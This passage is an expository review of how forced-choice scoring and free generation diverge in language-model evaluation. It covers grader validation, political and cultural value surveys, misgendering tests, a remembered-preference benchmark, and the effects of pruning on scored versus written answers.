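### A model judging against a reference

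A general-purpose language model can also compare a free answer with a reference, a method called answer matching. This method did well on questions that people had checked for a single clear answer, but the results are less stable when many answers are partly right.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash and three agents (DVD, AVP and Gaia) on six benchmarks of questions about videos. Gemini received the video directly, while the agents gathered evidence from it over several steps. With the options hidden, two judge models rated each answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. The researchers counted ratings of at least 80 as correct. Separately, a matcher assigned each answer to the closest option.

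The table shows the results on EgoSchema, a set of 500 five-option questions about long videos. The last column applies only to the agents.

| System | Options shown | Hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Hidden, GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Hidden, matched to options | Options shown at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% | – |
| Gaia | 81.0% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 72.8% | 80.8% |
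| DVD | 73.8% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| AVP | 71.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 72.1% | 69.6% |

Gemini's free answers were 22.6%, 30.2% or 73.9% correct, depending on the grader. The two judges gave them almost the same average rating, 58.2 and 58.0, but their accuracy figures differ because one judge rated more answers above the cut-off. Across all benchmarks, systems and judges, accuracy was 29.1 points lower on average with the options hidden. The drop would have been 13.0 points with a cut-off of 50 and 42.2 points with a cut-off of 90.

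Rerunning the same judge hardly changed the scores, with a median standard deviation of 0.03 points, but switching judges changed them by up to 11.9 points. Consistent scores from one judge therefore do not prove that it is accurate.

The references were also a problem because they were option texts, written to be distinguishable from the other options. An answer that described the right event in different words could lose credit, and Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that this widens the gap by an unknown amount.

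When annotators rechecked LVBench, another of the six benchmarks, they changed the reference answer for 313 of 1,530 answerable questions. Wrong reference answers distort accuracy under both readings, but they don't affect a disagreement rate that compares the chosen options directly.

### Matching answers to the options

The matcher in the video study received the question, the options and the free answer, but not the video. It had to return the option closest in meaning, or "none" if no option was a reasonable match. It returned "none" for 5.5% of Gemini's EgoSchema answers, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

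A vague or partly wrong answer can still be closer to the correct option than to the other four, so the matched score of 73.9% does not mean that 73.9% of the free answers were right. This matters less for a free-generation check, whose purpose is to find out which option the answer supports.

Matching closed less of the gap on some other benchmarks. On Video-MME v2, Gemini scored 68.2% with options. Its free answers scored 43.6% or 38.0%, depending on the judge, and 49.3% after matching.

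The type of matcher can matter more than whether the model saw the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had models write answers to MMLU questions with the options shown or hidden. They then matched the answers to the options using either a language model or a program that compares wording and similarity of meaning. For GPT-4.1 mini, the results were:

| | Matched by a language model | Matched by text similarity |
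|---|---|---|
| Options hidden | 81.6% | 46.7% |
| Options shown | 84.2% | 83.4% |

Text similarity worked well only when the model had seen the options, probably because it then reused their wording.

When a language model does the matching, its verdict can depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng kept the written answers the same and repeated the matching with the options in different orders. When the models had written their answers without seeing the options, the matched option changed at least once for 12.6% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 49.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. Each model matched its own answers and had to choose one of the options, so some changes may involve answers that fitted none of them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by allowing "none", and they can repeat the matching in another order to find unstable verdicts.

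### Showing the options at the end

The model can also match its own answer to one of the options. It works on the question first, then sees the options and chooses one, as in the text-based tests by Raman and colleagues.

Piercy and colleagues extended the idea to agents with a method they call option-delayed replay. An agent first answers the question without options while the software saves every step, including what the agent found in the video. The researchers then restore a saved point and add the options. From the halfway point, the agent can continue its search with the options in view, but from the last step it can only choose one of them.

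With the options added at the last step, all three agents scored within 3.4 points of their ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on all six benchmarks. Adding the options this way did better than matching the free answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Gaia, it recovered 79% to 100% of the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer accuracy, but a cut-off of 50 for the judges' ratings would widen that range to 33% to 100%.

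The method recovers so much because the agent still has all its evidence when it chooses. A free answer may leave out the detail that separates two options, and the matcher cannot recover it from the text. The agent can check each option against its notes, and it never returns "none". Restarting the agents from a saved point without giving them the options did not systematically change accuracy, so the restart itself did not explain the gain.

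These results suggest that the options mainly helped the agents choose an answer, and helped them much less to search. But the agents can make that choice partly by elimination and from clues in the options. Without any video, Gemini chose correctly on 47.6% of EgoSchema questions, where random guessing would get 20%.

Delayed options are useful for checking whether an agent gathered enough evidence to choose correctly, but they are a poor substitute for a free answer if the evaluator wants to know what a user would read.

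### Refusals, hedges and answers outside the list

Some free answers don't correspond to a single option. The evaluator should decide how to code them before seeing the results. One workable scheme is:

| Content of the answer | Code | Comparison with the scored option |
|---|---|---|
| One option, stated or clearly implied | That option | Same or different |
| A hedge that favours one option | That option, marked as hedged | Same or different |
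| A hedge that favours no option | Undecided | Different |
| Several options, or reasoning that contradicts the final choice | Conflicting | Different |
| Something not on the list, or "none of these" | Outside the list | Different |
| A refusal | Refusal | Different |
| A cut-off response or technical failure | Missing | Run again; report any that remain |

The second row follows an example from Molfese and colleagues, in which a response ended with the statement that the most probable answer "may be C". The human readers recorded C, but the text patterns matched no answer.

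Their readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses. Of these, 23 were conflicting, 15 had reached the length limit, 12 were irrelevant or rejected every option, 6 were refusals, and 2 paired an option's text with the wrong letter. Half of the 58 came from the prompt that asked for reasoning, and many of that prompt's failures were due to the length limit, which a single "invalid" code would have hidden.

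Other studies use parts of such a scheme. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) has a separate code for answers that choose several options, but uses one code for both unclear answers and rejections of every option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) treats abstaining as a valid answer, separate from formatting errors. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes answers its software could not extract from crashes and time-outs, but counts all of these as incorrect.

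Leaving out refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose a model is asked 200 questions and refuses 40 of them. On the other 160, its written choice differs from the scored one 16 times. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the disagreement rate is 16/160, or 10%. But candidate scoring also returned an option for each of the 40 refused questions, so counting those as disagreements raises the rate to 56/200, or 28%. The evaluator should report both figures, because the first measures how often the two choices differ when the model makes a written choice, and the second measures how often candidate scoring fails to predict the model's written response.

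Dropping unmatched answers can also reverse a comparison between models. In Hanna and Feng's test with hidden options and text-similarity matching, GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.7% on all 1,140 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 44.7%. The program failed to match 155 of GPT's answers and 230 of Claude's. On the matched answers alone, GPT scored 54.0% and Claude 56.0%.

### Checking the grader by hand

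To validate a grader, the evaluator needs people to label a sample of answers from the actual run. The labellers should see the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer, the scored option or the grader's verdict. Molfese and colleagues hid the correct answers and the models' names from their four labellers, and gave them all the same 200 responses to measure how often they disagreed. Human labels also contain errors. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined 80 disagreements between people and their labelling model, human misreading caused 19% and model misreading caused 17%.

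A small sample can reveal a bad grader, but it cannot show that a grader is nearly perfect. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports one clear error and one ambiguous case in a check of 100 extracted answers. One error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, the rate in the example at the start of this section. A person read only the cases that an automatic check had flagged and ten of the others, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

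The labelled sample provides two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true disagreements that the grader marks as different, and specificity is the share of true agreements that it marks as the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula to correct accuracy scores with these rates. Applied to disagreement, it is:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

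In the opening example, the correction gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, the true rate. In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so the corrected figure needs a wider confidence interval. Sensitivity is especially uncertain when disagreement is rare, because at a rate of 10%, 100 randomly chosen answers would contain only about 10 true disagreements.

The correction is unsafe when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in either rate become large errors in the result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that the denominator can also differ greatly between the models being graded. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B. Using one model's rates to correct both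 can make the less accurate model appear better, so the evaluator should label a separate sample for each model. Each prompt format also needs its own sample, because Molfese and colleagues found that the graders that worked almost perfectly with a set format made more errors when the models reasoned first.

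## Opinions, values and conduct: what models choose and what they write

Many forced-choice evaluations have no correct answers. Researchers give language models opinion polls, political quizzes and value questionnaires, then treat the chosen options as evidence of a disposition, such as a political leaning or closeness to one country's culture. Other researchers use forced choices to predict conduct, such as whether a model will use the right pronoun for someone.

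On a factual benchmark, the answer key helps evaluators notice faulty scoring. If the scores mostly reflect a preference for the letter A, accuracy drops towards chance. An opinion survey has no answer key, and arbitrary choices look like moderate or mixed opinions, so evaluators get no such warning.

The list of options may also leave out the model's usual response. Suppose a model replies to a statement about taxes 100 times, and writes a balanced summary in 90 replies, agrees in 4 and disagrees in 6. A forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" returns "disagree", with 60% of the rescaled probability. This ranks the two options correctly, but concluding that the model opposes the statement would be wrong for 94 of the 100 replies. Neutral replies to a science question would be failures to answer, but the developer may have intended them for a statement about taxes.

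### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers in which language models took the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. To see what this forcing did, Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models of the time, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each proposition and its four options without an instruction to choose. The model that chose most often picked an option for 75.8%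 of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never picked one.

They then read 100 of the replies that had not picked an option. In 95% of these, the model stressed that it could not have opinions. But 63% of the replies gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% refused to answer. So most of the replies that the test would reject contained arguments about the proposition.

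Four forcing prompts followed, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 always picked an option under all four. The GPT-3.5 models picked one for at least 80.6% of the propositions, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned harmful consequences. The same forcing prompt can therefore get an answer to every proposition from one model and almost no answers from another.

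The remaining tests used the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question with nearly the same meaning. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but rewording the question could move them further than the distance between where the website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

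In the last test, the models had no options to choose from and instead wrote short texts about the proposition, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the open-ended ones. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

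This one-way pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement, the open-ended format encourages disagreement, or both. That is simpler and more likely than the open-ended prompts having uncovered some 20 separate opinions that the multiple-choice test missed. In the texts that people labelled, 79% disagreed with the proposition and 16% agreed. A general tendency to agree or disagree can still look like an ideology, because the test adds up the answers. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved to the right, and most changes on social propositions moved in the libertarian direction.

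The study compared forced and freer generated text, which limits it as evidence about candidate scoring, because scored probabilities could behave differently from both. Its open-ended prompts also asked for a "clear stance", which left little room for the balanced replies that were so common without forcing. The open-ended answers were not fully stable either. Across the ten writing prompts, Mistral contradicted itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations that prompted the concern and limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

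### Simulating human survey answers

Some researchers want a model to predict how a particular person would answer a survey rather than give its own opinions. They can check the predictions against what people actually answered.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, used this standard to compare eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model. They gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real respondents to four surveys, three about voting in the United States or Germany and one about social change in the United States. The models produced 32 million simulated answers. For each method, the researchers varied the order of the options and whether they were labelled with letters.

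The table shows results for two of the surveys. The middle columns give the change in F1 score compared with scoring the first token. F1 measures correct predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it gives every option equal weight. The last column shows how well the answers from models with 32 to 70 billion parameters agreed when the researchers changed the order or labels of the options (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

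| Method | How it works | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2025 | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Scores each option by its first token | – | – | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | Does the same with all other tokens blocked | +0.08 | +0.07 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Scores the token after "My answer is" | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model writes one listed option in a fixed format | **+0.15** | **+0.22** | 0.74 |
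| Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasoning, then one listed option | +0.14 | +0.20 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | The model writes a probability for each option | +0.12 | **+0.22** | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | The model writes freely, then assigns its text to an option | +0.13 | +0.18 | **0.76** |
| Open-ended distribution | The model writes freely, then gives each option a probability | +0.11 | +0.18 | 0.69 |

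The five methods in which the model writes its answer came closer to the human data on both surveys. On the American survey about social change, the differences were much smaller, and reasoning before a restricted choice did best. The token methods did worse partly because the researchers counted invalid answers as wrong, and these were especially common with reasoning models. But the token methods also had lower agreement figures, which leave out runs with more than 10% invalid answers.

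The researchers also compared predicted and actual answers for whole groups, such as women or residents of one state. Asking the model to write a probability for each option worked well on all four surveys. But token scoring was not always worse than other methods. For the 2016 US election, no method predicted group answers significantly better than first-token probabilities, and three did significantly worse.

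Ahnert and colleagues advise against the token methods for simulating surveys and suggest trying restricted generation first. Free generation took far more compute and did not predict people's answers better overall. Reasoning did not consistently improve the predictions of reasoning models.

This advice does not apply directly to a free-generation check, because the study measured how closely each method matched people, not how often two methods gave the same answer for the same simulated person. A method that predicts voters well may also predict poorly what the model would write when a user asks for its own view. The agreement figures are more useful here because they show that scored answers can depend heavily on the order and labels of the options even when written answers are fairly stable.

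### Conflicting findings on cultural values

Research on cultural values has produced seemingly contradictory findings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them in its introduction to a new benchmark.

Two findings count against forced choices. According to the review, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models tended to choose the option labelled A whatever its content. Once the researchers corrected for order and label effects, the answers came close to random. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The models' answers matched human cultures more closely when the prompt did not force a choice, and reordering the options made the forced answers inconsistent. The review also mentions a small check by the developers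 of another benchmark, CDEval, in which five of six free answers from GPT-4 were balanced.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In a comparison close to a free-generation check, they scored the option letters for multiple-choice questions and had the models write open-ended answers to the same questions. Llama 3 classified the stance of each written answer. Across more than 300 topics, the large models were relatively consistent between the two formats, and more so on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

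The choice of topics and the choice of measure may each explain some of the difference from the Political Compass results. Röttger and colleagues counted changes in the majority answer. Moore and colleagues used a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. For two distributions, it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a model supports a policy 60% of the time in one format and 40% in the other, its majority answer changes, but the divergence is only about 0.03, which indicates near-agreement.

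In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) report the finding that most favours likelihood scoring. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and read the answers in three ways: by scoring the option letter, by using perplexity to score the letter and full option text together, and by sampling ten written answers. They also varied the prompt and the order and labels of the options. Scoring the full text gave the most stable results overall. Written answers were not consistently more stable than letter scores when the prompt changed, but in the Llama and Qwen models they were more stable when the order or labels of the options changed.

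Some of this stability may come from the way Shen and colleagues turned perplexities into shares. They divided one by each option's perplexity and rescaled the results to add up to one. Suppose two options are four tokens long and begin with the letters A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, and it is certain of the remaining three tokens in each option because it is copying them from the prompt. Letter scoring gives A 89% of the total, but perplexity averages over all four tokens, so A gets only 63%. Shares that are always close to even cannot move far, so the distributions would look stable whatever the model does.

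The results partly fit this explanation. Full-text scoring had the smallest shifts in distribution for every model, but its advantage in keeping the chosen answer the same was clearest for three older 7-billion-parameter models, BLOOMZ, Falcon and Mistral. The flattening cannot explain why the chosen answer changed less often, because in the example it leaves A in the lead.

Shen and colleagues note that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless, so they also tested whether the measured values predicted anything else. GPT-4 Turbo wrote everyday scenarios with two opposing actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home nearby, and the models rated each action. The ratings correlated only weakly with the measured values, at 0.1 to 0.3 in most cases. Written answers gave the highest correlations for some models,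 reaching about 0.4 for two Qwen models, but no method was reliably better than the others.

Written answers were at a disadvantage because the researchers divided the vote of any reply with no valid option equally among all the options. A model that refused every question would therefore look perfectly undecided, and its answers would never change. This may also partly explain why telling the model which country to represent sometimes affected the written answers less than the scored ones.

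These studies contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply different standards, and a method can do well by one and badly by another. Kabir and colleagues measured closeness to human cultures, Moore and colleagues measured agreement between formats, and Shen and colleagues mainly measured stability within each method. The most direct warning in the GYROval review comes from STONIC, which compared a 40-item value questionnaire with free-text responses to situations. Across 14 model configurations, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.04, so the questionnaire was almost useless for predicting which values the same model would express in writing.

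Didenko and colleagues nevertheless used forced choices for GYROval, in which models pick between two reasonable actions in 224 scenarios. The ranking of 20 models stayed broadly the same across topics and roles, even though their scores sometimes shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Eleven of the models also kept a similar order in Russian and at a different temperature.

However, the main run always showed the options in the same order. In the 141 scenarios where an automatic rule could identify which option counted towards the score, it was the second option in 129. A model that tended to pick the second option regardless of content would score high in every condition, which would also keep the ranking stable. A pilot test found no substantial order effect, but the researchers no longer have its details. GYROval also has no free-text version, so its stable rankings do not show that the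 models' written answers would match their choices.

Other researchers doubt that surveys can measure cultural alignment without much more checking. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the assumption that alignment is a property of the model and does not depend on the evaluation's design. In a case study, they showed that a narrow experiment and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* replaces the questionnaire with a comparison of how often values such as duty or independence appear in texts written by people and by models.

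### Misgendering

When a prompt states someone's pronouns, a model's choice of pronoun can be marked right or wrong. But a forced choice can miss what the model would do, because the model might avoid pronouns altogether when writing freely. *Agree to Disagree?* examines this with three existing datasets, MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF. Two were designed for scoring probabilities and one for generated text, so the researchers built the missing version of each to run both methods on matching material.

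A typical MISGENDERED item states that Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs and that Reise was very stoic, followed by "[MASK] rarely showed any emotion." For the scored version, the researchers filled the gap with each candidate pronoun and chose the one that gave the whole text the lowest perplexity. For the written version, they cut the text off before the gap, let the model continue, and used a simple rule to check the first pronoun in the continuation. They converted TANGO in the opposite direction, blanking out a pronoun in text the model had written and scoring the candidates for that gap.

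Across six open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, the two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those about people whose pronoun was "xe". On MISGENDERED, the correlation between the two results ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns (0 means no association), so much of the raw agreement was no more than chance would produce. Results on RUFF were similar. On TANGO, the correlations were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.76.

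The direction of the conversion is a likely explanation. In TANGO, the scored sentence came from the model's own writing, so both methods tested a sentence the model was inclined to produce. The MISGENDERED and RUFF sentences came from templates. The researchers conclude that the models would be unlikely to write them, which makes the pronoun scores for those sentences less relevant to actual use. Some of the conflict is also random, because the comparison used one sampled continuation per item and the same model often varied between correct and incorrect pronouns when sampled again.

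Two of the researchers read and labeled 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They agreed with each other 96% of the time on a shared sample, but for many models the automatic rule agreed with them less often. The rule missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to another person.

The reading also revealed behaviour that neither automatic method could measure. Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun. Llama 3.1 70B did this especially with "xe", although it wrote the other pronouns correctly. Some models added gendered words that the prompt did not support, such as calling Elizabeth a girl after the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his. Others commented on the pronouns. A scored choice always returns a pronoun, so it cannot distinguish a model that would use "xe" from one that would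 avoid pronouns. Avoiding them may be harmless in a single sentence, but a model that does so mainly for people with less common pronouns treats those people differently.

### When a remembered preference should not apply

Most of the results above come from older models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent ones on when an assistant should set aside a user's remembered preference.

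Each of the 1,227 items in PairPref pairs two situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request. In one item, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. The user still has the preference in both, but it should guide the answer only in the first.

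Each model took two tests on each pair of situations. In the selection test, it chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two departed from it, with or without acknowledging this, and one answered an unrelated request. A model succeeded if in the first situation it chose the reply that followed the preference, and in the second it chose either reply that departed from it. In the writing test, the models wrote their own replies without seeing any options. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each written reply used the preference and whether it suited the situation.

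In PairPref, the model selected from replies it was shown. The researchers did not score probabilities, so PairPref compares this kind of selection with free generation and does not test candidate scoring.

| Model | Pair success, selecting | Pair success, writing | Used the preference in both written answers | Same, for pairs the model got right when selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
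| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 90.1% |

Pair success ranged from 23.6% to 66.4% when models selected a reply and from 3.6% to 18.3% when they wrote one. Lu and colleagues warn that these rates are not directly comparable, because the tests have different rules. Picking replies at random would succeed on 12.5% of the pairs in the selection test, with a one in four chance of being right in the first situation and a two in four chance in the second. A written answer also has to complete the request in a way that suits the situation. The writing results leave out pairs in which either answer hedged, for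 example by recommending one thing if the user was alone and another if they had company, though such an answer might be useful to a real user.

A matched analysis avoids most of these problems. For each model, Lu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which it had chosen correctly in both situations and had given usable written answers without hedging. They then checked whether both written answers used the preference, whether or not the answers were otherwise suitable. Claude Opus 5's answers did so in 641 of 719 pairs, or 89.2%. The lowest figure for any model was 71.8%.

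The last two columns of the table are also nearly the same for every model, so whether a model chose correctly on a pair barely predicts whether it would wrongly apply the preference in writing. On the coffee pair, Opus chose the pour-over when the user had enough credit and the house drip coffee when they did not. But when it wrote its own answer to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another shop for coffee.

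One possible reason, which Lu and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that the visible replies make it explicit that the preference can be set aside. The replies also help when the prompt leaves out the user's preferences. When Lu and colleagues tested this, the five models still chose the preference-following reply 30% to 40% of the time in the first situation and less than 3% of the time in the second. That gap was more than half as large as the gap with the preferences included. Much of the selection score could therefore come from matching replies to situations, which a model cannot do when no replies are shown.

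The main weakness of the writing results is the automatic judge, because nobody checked its verdicts on written answers against human ones. But its average scores for preference use were much lower when the models wrote without access to the preferences, at 8 to 16 out of 100 across the six models, compared with 65 to 88 with access. The test material also has problems. Two human annotators checked 200 pairs of situations, some of which had been revised beforehand. Both confirmed the intended contrast in 90% of the pairs, and they agreed that none of the four replies was acceptable in 20 of the 400 situations. Errors on this scale could change the exact rates, but they are too small to account for the whole gap.

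Lu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to distinguish whether a preference is true from whether it applies. In the selection test, all eight models then chose the preference-following reply less often when it was wrong, with Opus's rate falling from 11.5% to 3.6%. The writing test gave mixed results for the five models with complete runs. GPT-6 Astra's pair success rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse. A developer who ran only the selection test would have missed these declines.

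## Models that have been compressed, steered or edited

Developers often compress a trained model to save memory, steer it towards or away from some behaviour, or edit individual facts. To find out what the change did, they usually run the same forced-choice test before and after. This comparison can mislead, because the change can also alter the difference between scored and written answers, which cancels out only if it stays constant.

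In an invented example, the correct answer to a question is a single token with probability 0.40. The strongest rival, at 0.30, is not on the list of candidates, and the most likely wrong candidate has 0.05. Compression changes these probabilities to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.04, respectively. Candidate scoring picks the correct answer both times, so the test shows no harm. But greedy decoding gives the correct answer before compression and the rival afterwards.

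Pruning a model can move its forced-choice and free-generation scores in opposite directions. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight of Mistral 7B's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The model's average on five multiple-choice tests, scored by log-likelihood, rose slightly from 69.3 to 69.8. Its average on five tasks with written output, including math problems and short programs, fell from 22.3 to 13.2. These averages come from different tasks, though, and the written ones may be harder for a damaged model.

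### The same questions in three formats

*The Benchmark Illusion*, published in June 2026, avoids that problem by using the same questions throughout. The researchers removed half of Qwen3 8B's weights with Wanda, a pruning method that picks the weights that matter least according to their size and the signals they receive on sample text. They tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a reading test in which the prompt includes the source passage. Pruning harms some languages much more than others, which gave the researchers many failures to study. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

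| Format | How the model answers | Mean normalised drop |
|---|---|---|
| Open generation | It writes an answer without seeing any candidates | 0.21 |
| Candidates shown | It sees the correct answer and three wrong ones, then writes an answer | 0.10 |
| Candidate scoring | The answer with the highest log-likelihood out of four counts as its choice | 0.05 |

The last column uses headroom normalisation, which compares each drop with the accuracy the model had to lose. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% with four candidates but close to 0% in open generation, so a ten-point drop means different things in the two formats. The usual formula, which fits the published scores, is

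normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − chance)

Under candidate scoring, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, so the normalised drop is 3.2/65, or 0.05.

Open generation and candidate scoring differ by 0.16. Listing the candidates in the prompt removes about two-thirds of that difference, 0.11, even though the model still writes its answer. A free-generation check that lists the candidates would therefore have missed much of the damage to open answers.

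The researchers also followed individual questions. Of those the intact model had answered correctly in both open generation and candidate scoring, about 27% became "recognition-only" after pruning, meaning that the model no longer wrote the correct answer but still gave it the highest score. The share ranged from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. Lucky guesses can explain only a little of this. If pruning had erased an answer completely, the model would still pick it one time in four, which would give one lucky success for every three questions failed in both formats, but few questions failed in both.

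Easy wrong answers do not explain the result either. The researchers replaced the wrong candidates with those spelled most like the correct answer. Scored accuracy started lower but fell by about as much, from 85.0% to 82.1%, and the recognition-only share was 26.5%. Two other models and a second dataset gave shares between 32% and 50%. Pruning with sample text in all the languages raised accuracy in both formats but left the difference between them almost unchanged, at 43.6 to 43.8 points.

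### Answers just below the top

On the recognition-only questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's next-token probabilities, compared with 17 on questions the intact model had already failed. A small change in the highest probabilities is therefore enough to lose a correct answer under greedy decoding.

Sampling recovered many of these answers. On a subset of 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model failed 560 questions under greedy decoding, and ten samples recovered 30.2% of them, well above the rate for the intact model's failures. The share was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so the model may have lost more of the answers in those two languages. The ten-sample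 figures are upper bounds on usable accuracy, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which sample is right.

Some of the apparent failures may be differences in style. The paper's main example asks when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with that date. The grader checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, so it marked the pruned model's reply wrong. When one solved example was added to the prompt, the loss from pruning fell from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The researchers acknowledge that the example may have helped partly by showing the expected style.

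He and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ranking of a few candidates can survive when the written answer does not. Let Δ*z* be the change that pruning makes to each token's logit, *p* the original next-token distribution and *q* the new one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, is approximately

KL(*p*‖*q*) ≈ Var(Δ*z*)/(2*T*²)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the variance weights each token by its original probability. Uneven shifts among the most probable tokens therefore change the distribution greatly. In the multiple-choice prompts that He and colleagues examined, the option letters were mostly not among those tokens. The letters' probabilities shifted less, and the same letter often remained the most probable option. When the options' total probability is this low, their scores are stable but a weak guide to what the model would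 write.

Written answers are also vulnerable because once the pruned model writes a different token, every later token depends on it. With four attention layers removed, Qwen2.5 7B could still solve a simple word problem about selling clips. With eight removed, it wrote a few ordinary words and then long strings of digits, although its multiple-choice results were still comparable to the original model's.

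### When pruning removes the ability itself

The pattern in *The Benchmark Illusion* does not hold for every model. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the two largest (8 and 14 billion) clearly lost more accuracy in open generation than in candidate scoring. In the smaller ones, candidate-scoring accuracy fell as much or more, so they often failed to recognise the answer too. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since the small Phi-3-mini had the highest recognition-only share of all.

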